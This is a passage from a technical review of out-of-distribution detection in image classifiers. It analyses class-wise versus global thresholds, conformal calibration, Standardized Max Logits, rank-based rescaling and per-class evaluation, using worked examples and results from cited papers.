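Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) show the trade-off between the two kinds of error more directly in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*. They trained a network to label each pixel in microscope images of mouse liver as healthy or as one of several known kinds of damage. They left dying cells and staining artefacts out of the training data and used them as OOD inputs. Their OOD score was the Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class, and its distribution differed greatly between classes. A global threshold that accepted 99% of all ID pixels suited healthy tissue but rejected a large share of the known damage.

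With class-wise thresholds, the detector flagged 3.64% of known damage as OOD, down from 28.08% with the global threshold. But the system mistook 10.51% of OOD pixels for known damage, up from 0.69%. Graf and colleagues prefer this outcome because known damage is likely to be more common than unknown damage. They consider labelling damaged tissue as healthy the most dangerous error, and it remained rare with both methods (0.20% global, 0.16% class-wise).

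This comparison probably overstates the effect of separate thresholds. Graf and colleagues chose each method's acceptance level on validation data, and it was 98.6% for the global threshold but 99.6% for the class-wise ones, so part of both changes comes from accepting more pixels overall. For MSP, the level was 99.8% in both cases, and class-wise thresholds slightly increased the share of known damage flagged as OOD, from 1.48% to 1.97%. The large benefit for the Mahalanobis distance may not extend to scores that are already similar across classes.

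### Do the thresholds hold on new images?

Guarrera and colleagues report that class-wise thresholds made the acceptance rate almost constant across classes. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, its standard deviation fell from 1.89 to 0.03 percentage points. A spread of 0.03 points is too small to have come from a test on new images. Even if every class had an underlying false alarm rate of exactly 5%, the rates measured on samples of 1,000 images would have a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 points.

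Rounding explains the reported figure much better. If a developer sets and tests a threshold on the same images, the acceptance rate misses 95% only because the count of accepted images must be a whole number. With n images in a class, the shortfall is between zero and 1/n, with a standard deviation of about 0.29/n. The table compares the two explanations, with each spread given as a standard deviation in percentage points.

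| | CIFAR-10 WideResNet | CIFAR-100 WideResNet | ImageNet DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images per class | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Reported spread, class-wise thresholds | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Spread expected from rounding | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Spread expected from sampling | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Reported spread, global threshold | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Global spread after removing sampling noise | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

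Also, with class-wise thresholds, no class's acceptance rate exceeded 95.0% on any of the seven classifiers, whereas roughly half the classes should exceed it on new images. Guarrera and colleagues almost certainly set and tested the thresholds on the same images, although they describe a separate validation set as the usual practice. Their figures for class-wise thresholds therefore show only that the thresholds fit those images.

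A threshold based on n images has its own error, which makes the true false alarm rate vary by about the amount in the sampling row. We estimate that on new images, class-wise thresholds would reduce the true spread on CIFAR-10 from about 1.8 to 0.7 points. They would not reduce it on CIFAR-100 (2.1 against 2.2 points), and would reduce it only slightly on ImageNet (3.7 against 3.1). They would still help in extreme cases, such as the ImageNet class with a false alarm rate of 27.1%, and more held-out images would improve them on every dataset. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to set a meaningful threshold for a class with very few samples.

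Graf and colleagues' results also suggest that class-wise thresholds can transfer poorly. They set the thresholds so that the detector flagged 0.4% of the pixels in each predicted class on the combined training and validation images. On the test images, it flagged 3.64% of known-damage pixels. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second groups pixels by true class, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference.

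### Are class-wise thresholds robust to label shift?

Guarrera and colleagues argue that class-wise thresholds are naturally robust to label shift because they treat each class separately. This would be exactly true if the classifier made no mistakes. In practice, the group of inputs predicted as "cat" also contains some dogs, and label shift changes their number. If ρ_jk is the share of true class j among the ID inputs predicted as class k, the false alarm rate in the group is

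FA_k = Σ_j ρ_jk P(S(x) ≥ λ_k | x is ID, y = j, ŷ(x) = k)

where y is the true class. Label shift leaves the probabilities in this sum unchanged but changes the shares ρ_jk.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of cats and 95% of dogs correctly, and the detector flags 3% of correctly labelled animals and 43% of mislabelled ones. With 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs, the group labelled "cat" contains 950 cats and 50 dogs, and its false alarm rate is 5%. If the number of dogs rises to 10,000, the group contains 950 cats and 500 dogs, and its false alarm rate rises to 16.8%. The rate in the group labelled "dog" falls from 5% to 3.2%. The overall rate stays at 5% because the detector flags 5% of cats and 5% of dogs. If it flagged cats and dogs at different rates, the overall rate would change too.

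The false alarm rate in a predicted class is therefore constant only if the mix of true classes within it stays fixed or the detector flags misclassified and correctly classified inputs equally often. In Krumpl and colleagues' experiments, GRAM's scores did not depend on whether the classifier was right, so class-wise thresholds should be less sensitive to label shift with GRAM than with MSP.

To test robustness, Guarrera and colleagues ran a second simulation that oversampled each class of test images by a random factor between 1 and 10, repeated 1,000 times. The rates varied considerably with a global threshold but stayed close to 5% with class-wise thresholds. Guarrera and colleagues do not state whether they recalculated the thresholds for each new mix of classes. If they did, the class-wise rates would stay close to 5% automatically because of how the thresholds are set.

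### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. For an OOD detector, the developer collects n held-out ID inputs that the classifier has assigned to class k and chooses a target false alarm rate a. The threshold λ_k is the r-th smallest of their scores, where

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags a new input predicted as class k if its score is above λ_k.

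The guarantee assumes that the new ID input and the n calibration inputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the r-th smallest calibration score with probability (n + 1 − r)/(n + 1). The choice of r keeps this probability at or below a. With 100 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest score, which gives a false alarm rate of 5/101, or 4.95%. The more obvious choice, the 95th smallest, would give 5.9%.

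With 19 calibration inputs, the threshold is the largest of their scores and the false alarm rate is exactly 5%. With 18, r is still 19, but there is no 19th score, so the threshold is infinite and the detector accepts every input in that class, including all OOD inputs. In general, a class needs at least (1/a) − 1 calibration inputs (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*), which is 99 for a target of 1%.

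The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for one particular set can be higher. Given n calibration inputs, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. With 19 inputs and a target of 5%, the rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter rule that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, a class would need at least 45 calibration inputs. Keeping all of a thousand classes below 5% at once with the same probability would require about 180 inputs per class, using a simple correction for the number of classes.

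#### Evidence from problems with many classes

Ding and colleagues studied these difficulties in ordinary classification. Their conformal classifiers output a set of possible labels for each image. The coverage of a class is the share of its images whose set contains the correct label. With a global threshold on ImageNet and a target of 90%, overall coverage was 89.8%, but coverage was 50.8% for water jugs and 99.2% for flamingos.

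They then measured how far each class's coverage was from 90%, on average, using separate images for calibration and testing. The results below are for ImageNet, with one minus the softmax probability as the score.

| Calibration images per class, on average | Global threshold | Class-wise thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 points | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 5.2 points | 5.4 points | 3.9 points |
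| 50 | 5.3 points | 3.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 75 | 5.2 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

With few images, class-wise thresholds gave less even results across classes than a global one. As a compromise, the clustered method groups classes that have similar scores at several quantiles and calculates one threshold per group. Classes with too few images get a threshold based on all classes. The guarantee holds for each group as a whole, and approximately for each class in a group if its classes have similar score distributions.

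Ding and colleagues suggest a global threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 calibration images, and a shared threshold for each cluster of classes when most have around 20 to 75. They recommend a separate threshold for each class when even the rarest class has about 100. These numbers are only a rough guide for OOD detection, because they come from a target error of 10% and a score that also reflects misclassification. A stricter false alarm target needs more images.

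Later methods are also meant to share information between classes. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) choose thresholds between the global and class-wise values. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) deals with classes that have no calibration data.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee can fail under label shift even when calibration inputs are grouped by predicted class. As in the example with cats and dogs, the shift changes the mix of true classes within each group, so new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

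Calibrating by true class avoids this problem. Each class has a score for how badly an input fits it, and the developer sets that class's threshold using held-out inputs that belong to the class. The detector flags a new input only if its score exceeds the threshold for every class. An ID cat therefore causes a false alarm only if its "cat" score exceeds the "cat" threshold, which happens with probability at most a. The same holds for every true class, so the overall false alarm rate is at most a for any mix of classes. However, the detector misses any OOD input that scores at or below the threshold for even one class. The false alarm rate among inputs predicted as "cat" can also exceed a, because the guarantee applies to each true class, not each predicted class.

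Exchangeability can fail even without label shift. Because a robot's successive states depend on each other, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) treats each whole trajectory as one calibration example when setting its conformal threshold. Neighbouring pixels in a microscope image also depend on each other, so a million pixels from a few slides may provide much less information than a million independent pixels would.

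The guarantee also holds only on average over the inputs in a class. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied conformal prediction separately for each predicted class to spectra of short-lived events in the sky, such as supernovae. Coverage fell short among spectra with high anomaly scores, so they also divided each class by anomaly score. They describe their guarantees as valid under arbitrary distribution shift as long as the calibration set remains exchangeable, but many shifts violate that condition.

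A conformal threshold calibrated on ID data limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of misses. Sasli and colleagues' classifier was not trained on blazars, a kind of active galaxy. It classified 10 of 11 blazars as cataclysmic variables, a kind of binary star, with an average confidence of 0.79. A detector could have exactly the target false alarm rate for cataclysmic variables and still miss every blazar.

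### One confidence threshold in selective classification

Selective classification raises a similar problem without OOD inputs. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, for example by referring the case to a person. Raising the threshold usually makes the remaining answers more accurate on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) examines whether every group of inputs benefits.

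They used five datasets of images and text in which a classifier can rely on a misleading cue, and formed a group for each combination of label and cue. In Waterbirds, for example, one group consists of water birds photographed against land. As the classifiers abstained more often, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but results for the least accurate group varied:

- On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the cases. In the second-worst group, it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points.
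- On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell.
- On Waterbirds and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which equals the confidence for a correct answer and minus the confidence for a wrong one. The classifier abstains when the margin is close to zero. Suppose the margins in one group are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Its accuracy is 84% without abstentions and 96% with a confidence threshold of 1. In a second group with mean −0.25 and the same standard deviation, accuracy falls from 40% to 32%, because abstaining removes a larger proportion of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution, abstaining raises accuracy in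 a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below.

They also compared each classifier with an artificial reference that had the same numbers of correct and wrong answers at each threshold but distributed them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group, so the threshold mainly helped groups that were already accurate. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), a model with a confidence threshold abstains most often on the smallest subgroups, for which it has the least data. This resembles the false alarms that a global OOD threshold causes in rare classes.

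The comparison with OOD detection is limited because Jones and colleagues measured accuracy on accepted ID inputs, and their classifiers were not given each input's group. They therefore could not use a separate threshold for each group, whereas an OOD detector always has access to the predicted class. But separate thresholds would not have helped the worst group in CelebA, where more confident answers were more likely to be wrong. This corresponds to a within-class AUROC below 0.5, which no choice of threshold can change.

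Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained classifiers with group DRO, which minimises the error in whichever group currently has the largest error. This method requires group labels for the training data. The resulting classifiers had similar accuracy in all groups before abstaining, and a single confidence threshold then improved accuracy in the worst group on every dataset.

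## Can scores be made comparable across classes, and what does that repair?

A developer can rescale the scores of each predicted class so that one threshold works for all classes, instead of setting a separate threshold for each. Because the rescaled scores share a common scale, a system can also rank and average them across classes. Rescaling can raise the global AUROC considerably, but it cannot improve detection within any class, which requires a detector that uses more information about the predicted class.

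### Standardized Max Logits

In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) rescaled the maximum logit of a segmentation network, which assigns a class such as "road" or "train" to every pixel of a street photograph. They trained it on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes with nineteen labelled classes. None of these classes covers dogs, so the network may label a dog on the road as "road", and the detector has to flag those pixels as anomalous.

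They first plotted the maximum logit separately for each predicted class on Fishyscapes Static, in which unfamiliar objects are pasted into Cityscapes photographs. For each class, one box shows the middle half of the values for ID pixels and another shows the same for anomalous pixels. The ranges differ between classes. Anomalous pixels labelled "road", for example, can have higher maximum logits than ordinary pixels labelled "train", and a single threshold between the two accepts the anomaly and flags the train. The boxes leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so they do not show how well the score works within a class at the thresholds that matter for FPR95.

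Standardized Max Logits (SML) removes these differences with two numbers per class. If L(x) is the maximum logit of pixel x and k is its predicted class, then

SML(x) = (L(x) − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the maximum logit over all training pixels that the network assigns to class k. The OOD score is −SML(x).

Suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 for pixels classified as "road", and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for pixels classified as "train". An anomalous pixel classified as "road" with a maximum logit of 14 gets a standardized max logit (SML) of −3. An ordinary pixel classified as "train" with a maximum logit of 9 gets −0.33. The ordinary pixel ranks as more anomalous by maximum logit, but SML reverses the order.

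The method needs no anomalous examples or retraining, and it added less than a millisecond to the network's 60.5 milliseconds per image. Jung and colleagues measured its effect on the validation set of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which contains 100 photographs of streets with real obstacles. They also tested two further steps that use neighbouring pixels.

| Score | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
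|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 92.00% | 18.77% | 38.13% |
| SML | 96.54% | 27.61% | 15.46% |
| SML with boundary correction | 96.82% | 31.63% | 14.58% |
| SML with smoothing | 96.70% | 36.00% | 15.65% |
| SML with both | 96.89% | 36.55% | 14.53% |

FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution (ID) pixels flagged, as is usual in anomaly segmentation. Standardising alone cut it by more than half, but the detector still flagged more than one in seven ID pixels.

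The boundary correction replaces scores near the border between two predicted classes with averages of scores from further inside the regions. Smoothing then averages each score with those around it. Together, the two steps slightly worsened the unstandardised maximum logit, lowering its AUROC by 0.51 points and raising its FPR95 by 2.60 points. Jung and colleagues explain that the same maximum logit means different things in different classes, so averaging across a border makes sense only after standardising. A common scale therefore helps with averaging scores as well as with choosing a threshold.

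False alarms also make the segmentation worse, because a flagged pixel loses its class label. Without a detector, the network's mean IoU (the overlap between predicted and true regions) on ordinary Cityscapes scenes was 80.33%. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, it fell to 26.19% with the maximum logit but only to 68.65% with the full SML method.

Newer detectors have much better results than SML, although the comparison is indirect. *PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) compares its method with other recent ones on Fishyscapes Lost and Found and on Road Anomaly, a set of web photographs of unusual road hazards. The paper does not include SML, so the first row below comes from Jung and colleagues. The results for UNO, a 2024 method, are for a version trained without auxiliary OOD data.

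| Detector | Lost and Found: average precision, FPR95 | Road Anomaly: average precision, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| SML with both extra steps | 36.55%, 14.53% | 25.82%, 49.74% |
| PixOOD, unified version | 69.37%, 4.84% | 84.13%, 10.93% |
| UNO | 74.75%, 6.82% | 82.43%, 9.20% |

Both papers test image resynthesis, an older method, and report similar average precision on Lost and Found (5.70% and 4.65%), so differences in the test set-up probably explain little of the gap between SML and PixOOD. Differences in the networks may explain much more. PixOOD uses features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision transformer, while the SML results come from a ResNet-101 trained on Cityscapes. The table shows that SML is no longer competitive as a complete system, but it doesn't show whether standardising by class would still help a newer one.

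### Why rescaling cannot help within a class

Standardising is one of many ways to rescale scores by class. Let g_k be a strictly increasing function for each class k, and replace the score S(x) with g_k(S(x)) for every input predicted as k. Now take an ID input x and an OOD input x′, both predicted as k. Because g_k is increasing,

g_k(S(x′)) > g_k(S(x)) exactly when S(x′) > S(x)

and tied scores stay tied. Every comparison within the class has the same outcome as before, so the within-class AUROC does not change.

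The global AUROC is the sum of p_k q_l A_kl over all pairs of classes. Rescaling the scores does not change the classifier's predictions, so the shares p_k and q_l stay the same. The within-class terms A_kk also stay the same, so rescaling can change only the cross-class terms.

For the maximum logit, S = −L, and the standardised OOD score is (S + μ_k)/σ_k. Within each predicted class, this score increases linearly with S, so standardising doesn't change how pixels in that class are ranked. The entire gain in AUROC from 92.00% to 96.54% therefore came from pairs of pixels with different predicted classes.

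The two values also limit how many errors were within classes. The maximum logit ranked 8.00% of all pairs wrongly, counting a tie as half an error, and SML ranked 3.46% wrongly. Errors within classes are the same for both scores, so they make up at most 3.46% of all pairs. At least 4.54 of the 8.00 percentage points, or 57% of the maximum logit's errors, therefore involved two different predicted classes, which makes offsets between classes the larger part of the problem in this road-scene test.

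The proof does not cover the extra steps with neighbouring pixels. After averaging, two pixels that had the same score get different scores if their surroundings differ, so the order within a class can change. Averaging raised the AUROC by only another 0.35 points, but average precision rose from 27.61% to 36.55%.

It also does not cover every class-specific change. For example, dividing the logits by a class-specific temperature before the softmax can reorder the MSP scores within a class. Suppose one input's second and third logits are 1 and 10 below its top logit, while another input's are both 2.1 below. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.80 at a temperature of 1, but 0.54 and 0.46 at a temperature of 4, so the order reverses. The top probability depends on all the logits, so changing the temperature is not the same as rescaling the finished score.

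### Replacing scores with ranks

The most thorough rescaling replaces each score with its rank among the ID scores of the same predicted class:

R(x) = P(S(X) < S(x) | X is ID and ŷ(X) = ŷ(x))

An input with a rank of 0.95 scores higher than 95% of the ID inputs with the same predicted class. Thresholding the ranks at 0.95 is therefore equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each predicted class that gives a 5% false alarm rate.

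The global AUROC of the ranks has a simple form. Assume that there are no ties, so that the ranks of ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every class. An OOD input with rank r then scores higher than a random ID input from any class k with probability r. The average rank of the OOD inputs predicted as class l is the probability that a random one of them scores higher than a random ID input in class l, which is the within-class AUROC A_ll. After the rescaling, A_kl therefore equals A_ll for every k. The shares p_k add up to one, so

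Global AUROC of the ranks = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l A_ll = Σ_l q_l A_ll

This is the mean of the within-class AUROCs, weighted by each class's share of the OOD inputs, and it equals the area under Janes and Pepe's covariate-adjusted ROC curve. It no longer depends on how the ID inputs are divided among the classes.

In the earlier test set of eight ID and eight OOD inputs, the OOD inputs labelled "cat" have ranks of 0.75 and 1. Those labelled "dog" have ranks of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

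| ID input predicted as | OOD input predicted as | AUROC of the scores | AUROC of the ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| dog | dog | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cat | dog | 0.917 | 0.50 |
| dog | cat | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| all | all | 0.67 | 0.59 |

The global AUROC falls even though the detector is as good as before within each class. Most OOD inputs have the label "dog", and scores within that class do not help separate OOD from ID inputs. These OOD inputs previously outranked ID cats only because dogs tend to score higher.

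For the three two-class examples, the global AUROC of the ranks equals the adjusted area given earlier. It stays at 0.96 in example A (rare failure), falls from 0.89 to 0.50 in example B (borrowed separation) and rises from 0.87 to 0.98 in example C (hidden skill). A fall after calibration, as in example B, therefore does not prove that calibration made the detector worse. Calibration gives every class the same false alarm rate but cannot equalize their miss rates, and in example A the calibrated AUROC still hides the failing class.

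The formula also shows that a calibrated AUROC can be high even when detection fails in some classes. If detection is perfect in some classes and no better than chance in the others, the AUROC is one minus half the share of OOD inputs in the failing classes. If SML had calibrated the road scenes perfectly, its AUROC of 96.54% could still have included chance performance on up to 7% of the anomalous pixels.

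### How close is standardising to ranking?

When the OOD scores of ID inputs are normally distributed in every class, standardising and ranking put all inputs in the same order. Otherwise, standardising matches only the mean and spread across classes. Suppose these scores are normally distributed in one class and exponentially distributed, with a long upper tail, in another. After standardising, a threshold of 3 flags 0.13% of ID inputs in the first class and 1.8% in the second. An evaluator who uses SML should still check the false alarm rate of each class.

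Standardising helps when data are scarce, because it requires estimating only a mean and a standard deviation for each class. If the scores are normally distributed, a cut-off based on these two numbers needs about half as many samples as an empirical 5% cut-off to reach the same precision. However, the two numbers are easy to get wrong if they are calculated on training images. An overfitted network may produce higher maximum logits on its training images than on new ones, and the gap may differ between classes.

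### When separate calibration does worse

PixOOD reports that calibrating each class separately did much worse than using a single calibration for all classes. It divides an image into small patches and describes each by two numbers, a classifier logit and the distance to the nearest of up to 1,000 representative points for a class. It then fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to the ID patches. A new patch's OOD score is the estimated share of ID patches that are less unusual than it, which is a rank in the sense above.

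Vojíř and colleagues tested two versions. The per-class version estimates a separate distribution for each class and scores a patch against the distribution for its predicted class. The unified version uses one distribution for all patches, based on each patch's highest logit and its distance to the nearest representative point of any class.

| Area evaluated | Version | Mean average precision | Mean FPR95 |
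|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Per-class, predicted class | 55.21% | 18.33% |
| Whole image | Unified | 76.75% | 7.88% |
| Road only | Per-class, road and sidewalk | 94.80% | 1.64% |
| Road only | Unified | 87.08% | 3.56% |

They attribute the unified version's advantage on the whole image to class frequencies. A single calibration on all ID patches gives most weight to the common classes, which cover large areas of a street scene, so it produces fewer false alarms in those areas. They also found that the per-class version consistently made errors at the borders between classes.

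Misclassification is a likely explanation for those errors. The per-class version estimates each class's distribution from patches whose true label is that class. If the classifier mistakes a patch of sidewalk for road, the detector compares it with real road patches and may score it as unusual. SML avoids this mismatch because it computes each class's mean and standard deviation from all pixels predicted as that class, including misclassified ones.

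The experiment does not isolate the effect of calibration, because the two versions also use different logits and distances. It is still a good reason not to assume that the large gain from SML will carry over to other detectors.

The per-class design worked best when only the road mattered. In that test, the detector ignored the predicted class and used the lower of the scores for "road" and "sidewalk", so a patch counted as normal if it fitted either class. Adding "sidewalk" raised the average precision above the 90.77% achieved with "road" alone, mainly by reducing false alarms along the edge of the road. A developer who knows in advance which classes are safe in a given area can use that knowledge instead of the classifier's prediction.

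### Adjusting the class probabilities

Another correction addresses classifiers that are much more confident in some classes than in others. *A Simple Adjustment Improves Out-of-Distribution Detection for Any Classifier*, a blog post by Tkachenko, Mueller and Northcutt for the software developer Cleanlab, gives the example of an ImageNet classifier that is overconfident about bananas but underconfident about ten classes of similar lizards.

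They calculate the average probability c_k that the classifier gives to class k on training images that belong to that class. If c̄ is the largest of these averages, the adjusted probabilities are

p̃_k = (p_k − c_k + c̄) / Z

where Z makes them add up to one. The detector then computes MSP or the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, from p̃ instead of p. If the classifier has the same average confidence in every class, the adjustment has no effect.

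The original probabilities add up to one, so Z is the same for every input. For MSP, the adjustment therefore produces the same order as the score

S = −max_k (p_k − c_k)

This resembles Jiang and colleagues' correction for rare classes, but uses a class's average confidence instead of its share of the training data. Suppose the average confidence c_k is 0.95 for bananas and 0.50 for each kind of lizard. A real lizard image has a top probability of 0.55, while an OOD image classified as a banana has 0.80. MSP rates the lizard as more unusual. Subtracting each image's top probability from c_k gives the lizard a score of −0.05 and the OOD image a score of 0.15, which correctly ranks the OOD image as more unusual.

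Like Jiang and colleagues' correction, the adjustment leaves the within-class AUROC unchanged as long as the predicted class also has the largest difference p_k − c_k. This condition fails, for example, for an image with probabilities of 0.55 for "banana" and 0.45 for one kind of lizard if the differences are −0.40 and −0.05, because the score then comes from the lizard class. The entropy version can also change the order of images within a class because it uses all the adjusted probabilities.

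Tkachenko and colleagues tested the adjustment with Swin Transformers, a type of image network, on CIFAR-10 paired with CIFAR-100 and on handwritten digits paired with pictures of clothing. They used the original balanced training sets and imbalanced versions. In the imbalanced ten-class sets, four classes each had 22% of the images and the other six had 2% each. They report a clear gain in AUROC for many of the pairs, but they compute it with the classes pooled, so the gain may come entirely from removing offsets.

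The post presents the adjustment as new. Its references include a 2022 workshop paper by Kuan and Mueller on baselines for OOD detection, but the post does not credit that paper with the method.

### Nearest neighbours within a class

A detector can change the order of inputs within a class if it uses information that the original score leaves out. Nearest-neighbour distance, for example, normally does not use the labels of the training images. Suppose a classifier labels a picture of a fox as "cat". In the feature space, the fox is 0.2 from its nearest training images, which are dogs, and 0.6 from the nearest cats. An ordinary cat is 0.3 from other cats. The cat therefore scores as more unusual than the fox under the usual distance, but measuring distance only to training images of the predicted class gives the right order.

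Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X Methodology*, build a detector on this idea:

1. The method finds the training images in the predicted class whose features are closest to those of the new input, usually 500 of them.
2. For each of these neighbours, it finds the distances to that neighbour's own nearest neighbours.
3. A Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares the two sets of distances. The p-value is low if the new input is further from its neighbours than they are from theirs, and a low p-value indicates an OOD input.

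The method thus searches only one class and accounts for how tightly the training images cluster around the new input. This adjustment for clustering works partly like a calibration. If a class's images are widely scattered, all distances in that class are large, but the test compares them with other large distances.

The table shows the AUROC of ordinary nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) and of STOOD-X on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

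| ID dataset and network | Near OOD: KNN → STOOD-X | Far OOD: KNN → STOOD-X |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.7% → 89.5% | 93.1% → 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2% → 80.4% | 82.3% → 81.2% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 81.8% → 82.2% | 93.5% → 90.5% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 70.1% → 77.7% | 88.6% → 85.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 74.1% → 81.9% | 90.8% → 92.2% |

STOOD-X was better in five of the ten comparisons. It gained more than seven points on near OOD with both ImageNet-1K networks, where similar classes are most likely to make the ordinary distance unreliable. Sevillano and colleagues used the near-OOD AUROC to choose the share of features for each dataset and network. That favours their method, but on ImageNet-1K the choice changed the near-OOD result by less than 0.2 points, far too little to explain the gain.

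The method needs many examples per class. On the ImageNet-1K vision transformer (ViT-B/16), increasing the number of neighbours from 9 to 500 raised the near-OOD AUROC from 72.3% to 81.7%. A class with twenty training images cannot provide 500 neighbours, so the method may help rare classes least, even though they most need better detection.

Restricting neighbours to the predicted class also makes misclassified ID inputs look unusual. An image of a dog that is classified as "cat" may be close to other dogs but far from cats. Sevillano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the classifier is unreliable on such inputs. As with MSP, whether this is an advantage depends on the detector's purpose.

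Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, use distances to all the classes. They measure distance between vectors of logits and define

S = d + min_c d_c − mean of d_c over the other classes

where d is the distance to the k-th nearest training image of any class and d_c is the distance to the k-th nearest one in class c. The nearest class need not be the predicted one. The score is high when an input is far from the training data or when no class is much closer than the rest. With two classes, for example, an input at a distance of 1 from the cats and 9 from the dogs gets 1 + 1 − 9 = −7. One at distances of 1 and 3 gets −1, so it ranks as more unusual although its ordinary nearest-neighbour distance is the same.

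With 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the new score raised the average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 81.80% to 90.28% for an ordinary network. For a Bayesian network, which averages the logits over 500 sampled sets of weights, the average rose from 81.25% to 90.88%. The class information improved a weak detector, but the maximum logit, which is much simpler, still did better on both networks, with 90.69% and 92.58%. On handwritten digits with 1,000 training images, the Bayesian version of the new score did slightly better than the maximum logit, with 93.83% against 93.52%.

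### Filtering features by predicted class

A third approach changes the features before computing a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, find the directions in which the training features of each class vary most, using principal component analysis. For a new input with features h and predicted class k, they compute

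ĥ = P_k P_kᵀ (h − μ_k) + μ_k

where μ_k is the mean feature vector of the class and the columns of P_k are its main directions of variation. This keeps the differences from the class mean that are typical of the class and removes the rest. A detector can then use ĥ instead of h, or use the distance between them, called the reconstruction error, as its score.

The earlier example of an airplane labelled "cat" shows how this can help. The cat and the airplane both had a value of 3 for pointed shapes, but the cat had a fur value of 5 and the airplane had 0. Suppose cats vary in shape but always have a fur value of 5. The filter leaves the cat at (3, 5) and moves the airplane from (3, 0) to (3, 5), so their reconstruction errors are 0 and 5. MSP, maximum logit and energy still cannot separate the two images after filtering, because the classifier uses only shape. The improvement depends on a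 network that computes the fur value and a score that uses it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the filter on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They report AUGRC, the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Because they compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, a lower AUGRC on the same test set always means a higher AUROC, but the size of the change depends on the share of OOD images.

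Filtering by predicted class improved the reconstruction error score by 38.6 AUGRC points on the convolutional network, with gains in all 32 comparisons, and by 11.6 points on the transformer, with gains in 26 of 32. GradNorm improved by 5.91 points on the transformer, with gains in 25 of 32. But CTM, a score based on cosine similarity, became significantly worse on the convolutional network. On that network, a single filter for all classes worked better than filtering by class for CTM and two other feature-based scores.

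They suggest that the convolutional network's features already cluster tightly around the class means, so one set of directions is enough for all classes. The fine-tuned transformer keeps variation from its earlier training, which a separate filter for each class can remove. Their feature measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove that the clustering causes the difference.

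The main results for all three approaches pool the predicted classes, so they do not show which classes improved. They also do not separate the effect of new information from that of a better common scale. An evaluator could separate the two by converting both the original and the new scores to ranks within each predicted class. Any remaining difference in global AUROC would come from a different order within the classes.

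## How should a per-class evaluation be run, and when is the global figure enough?

A per-class evaluation divides the test set among the predicted classes, so the result for each class depends on far fewer images than the global AUROC does. With a thousand classes, some will look like failures by chance alone. A few mislabelled test images can also make a class look like a failure.

### How precise is a within-class AUROC?

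The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repeated samples of the same size. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the AUROC, which they developed for comparing medical imaging methods. For a class with n ID inputs, m OOD inputs and a true within-class AUROC of A, it is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

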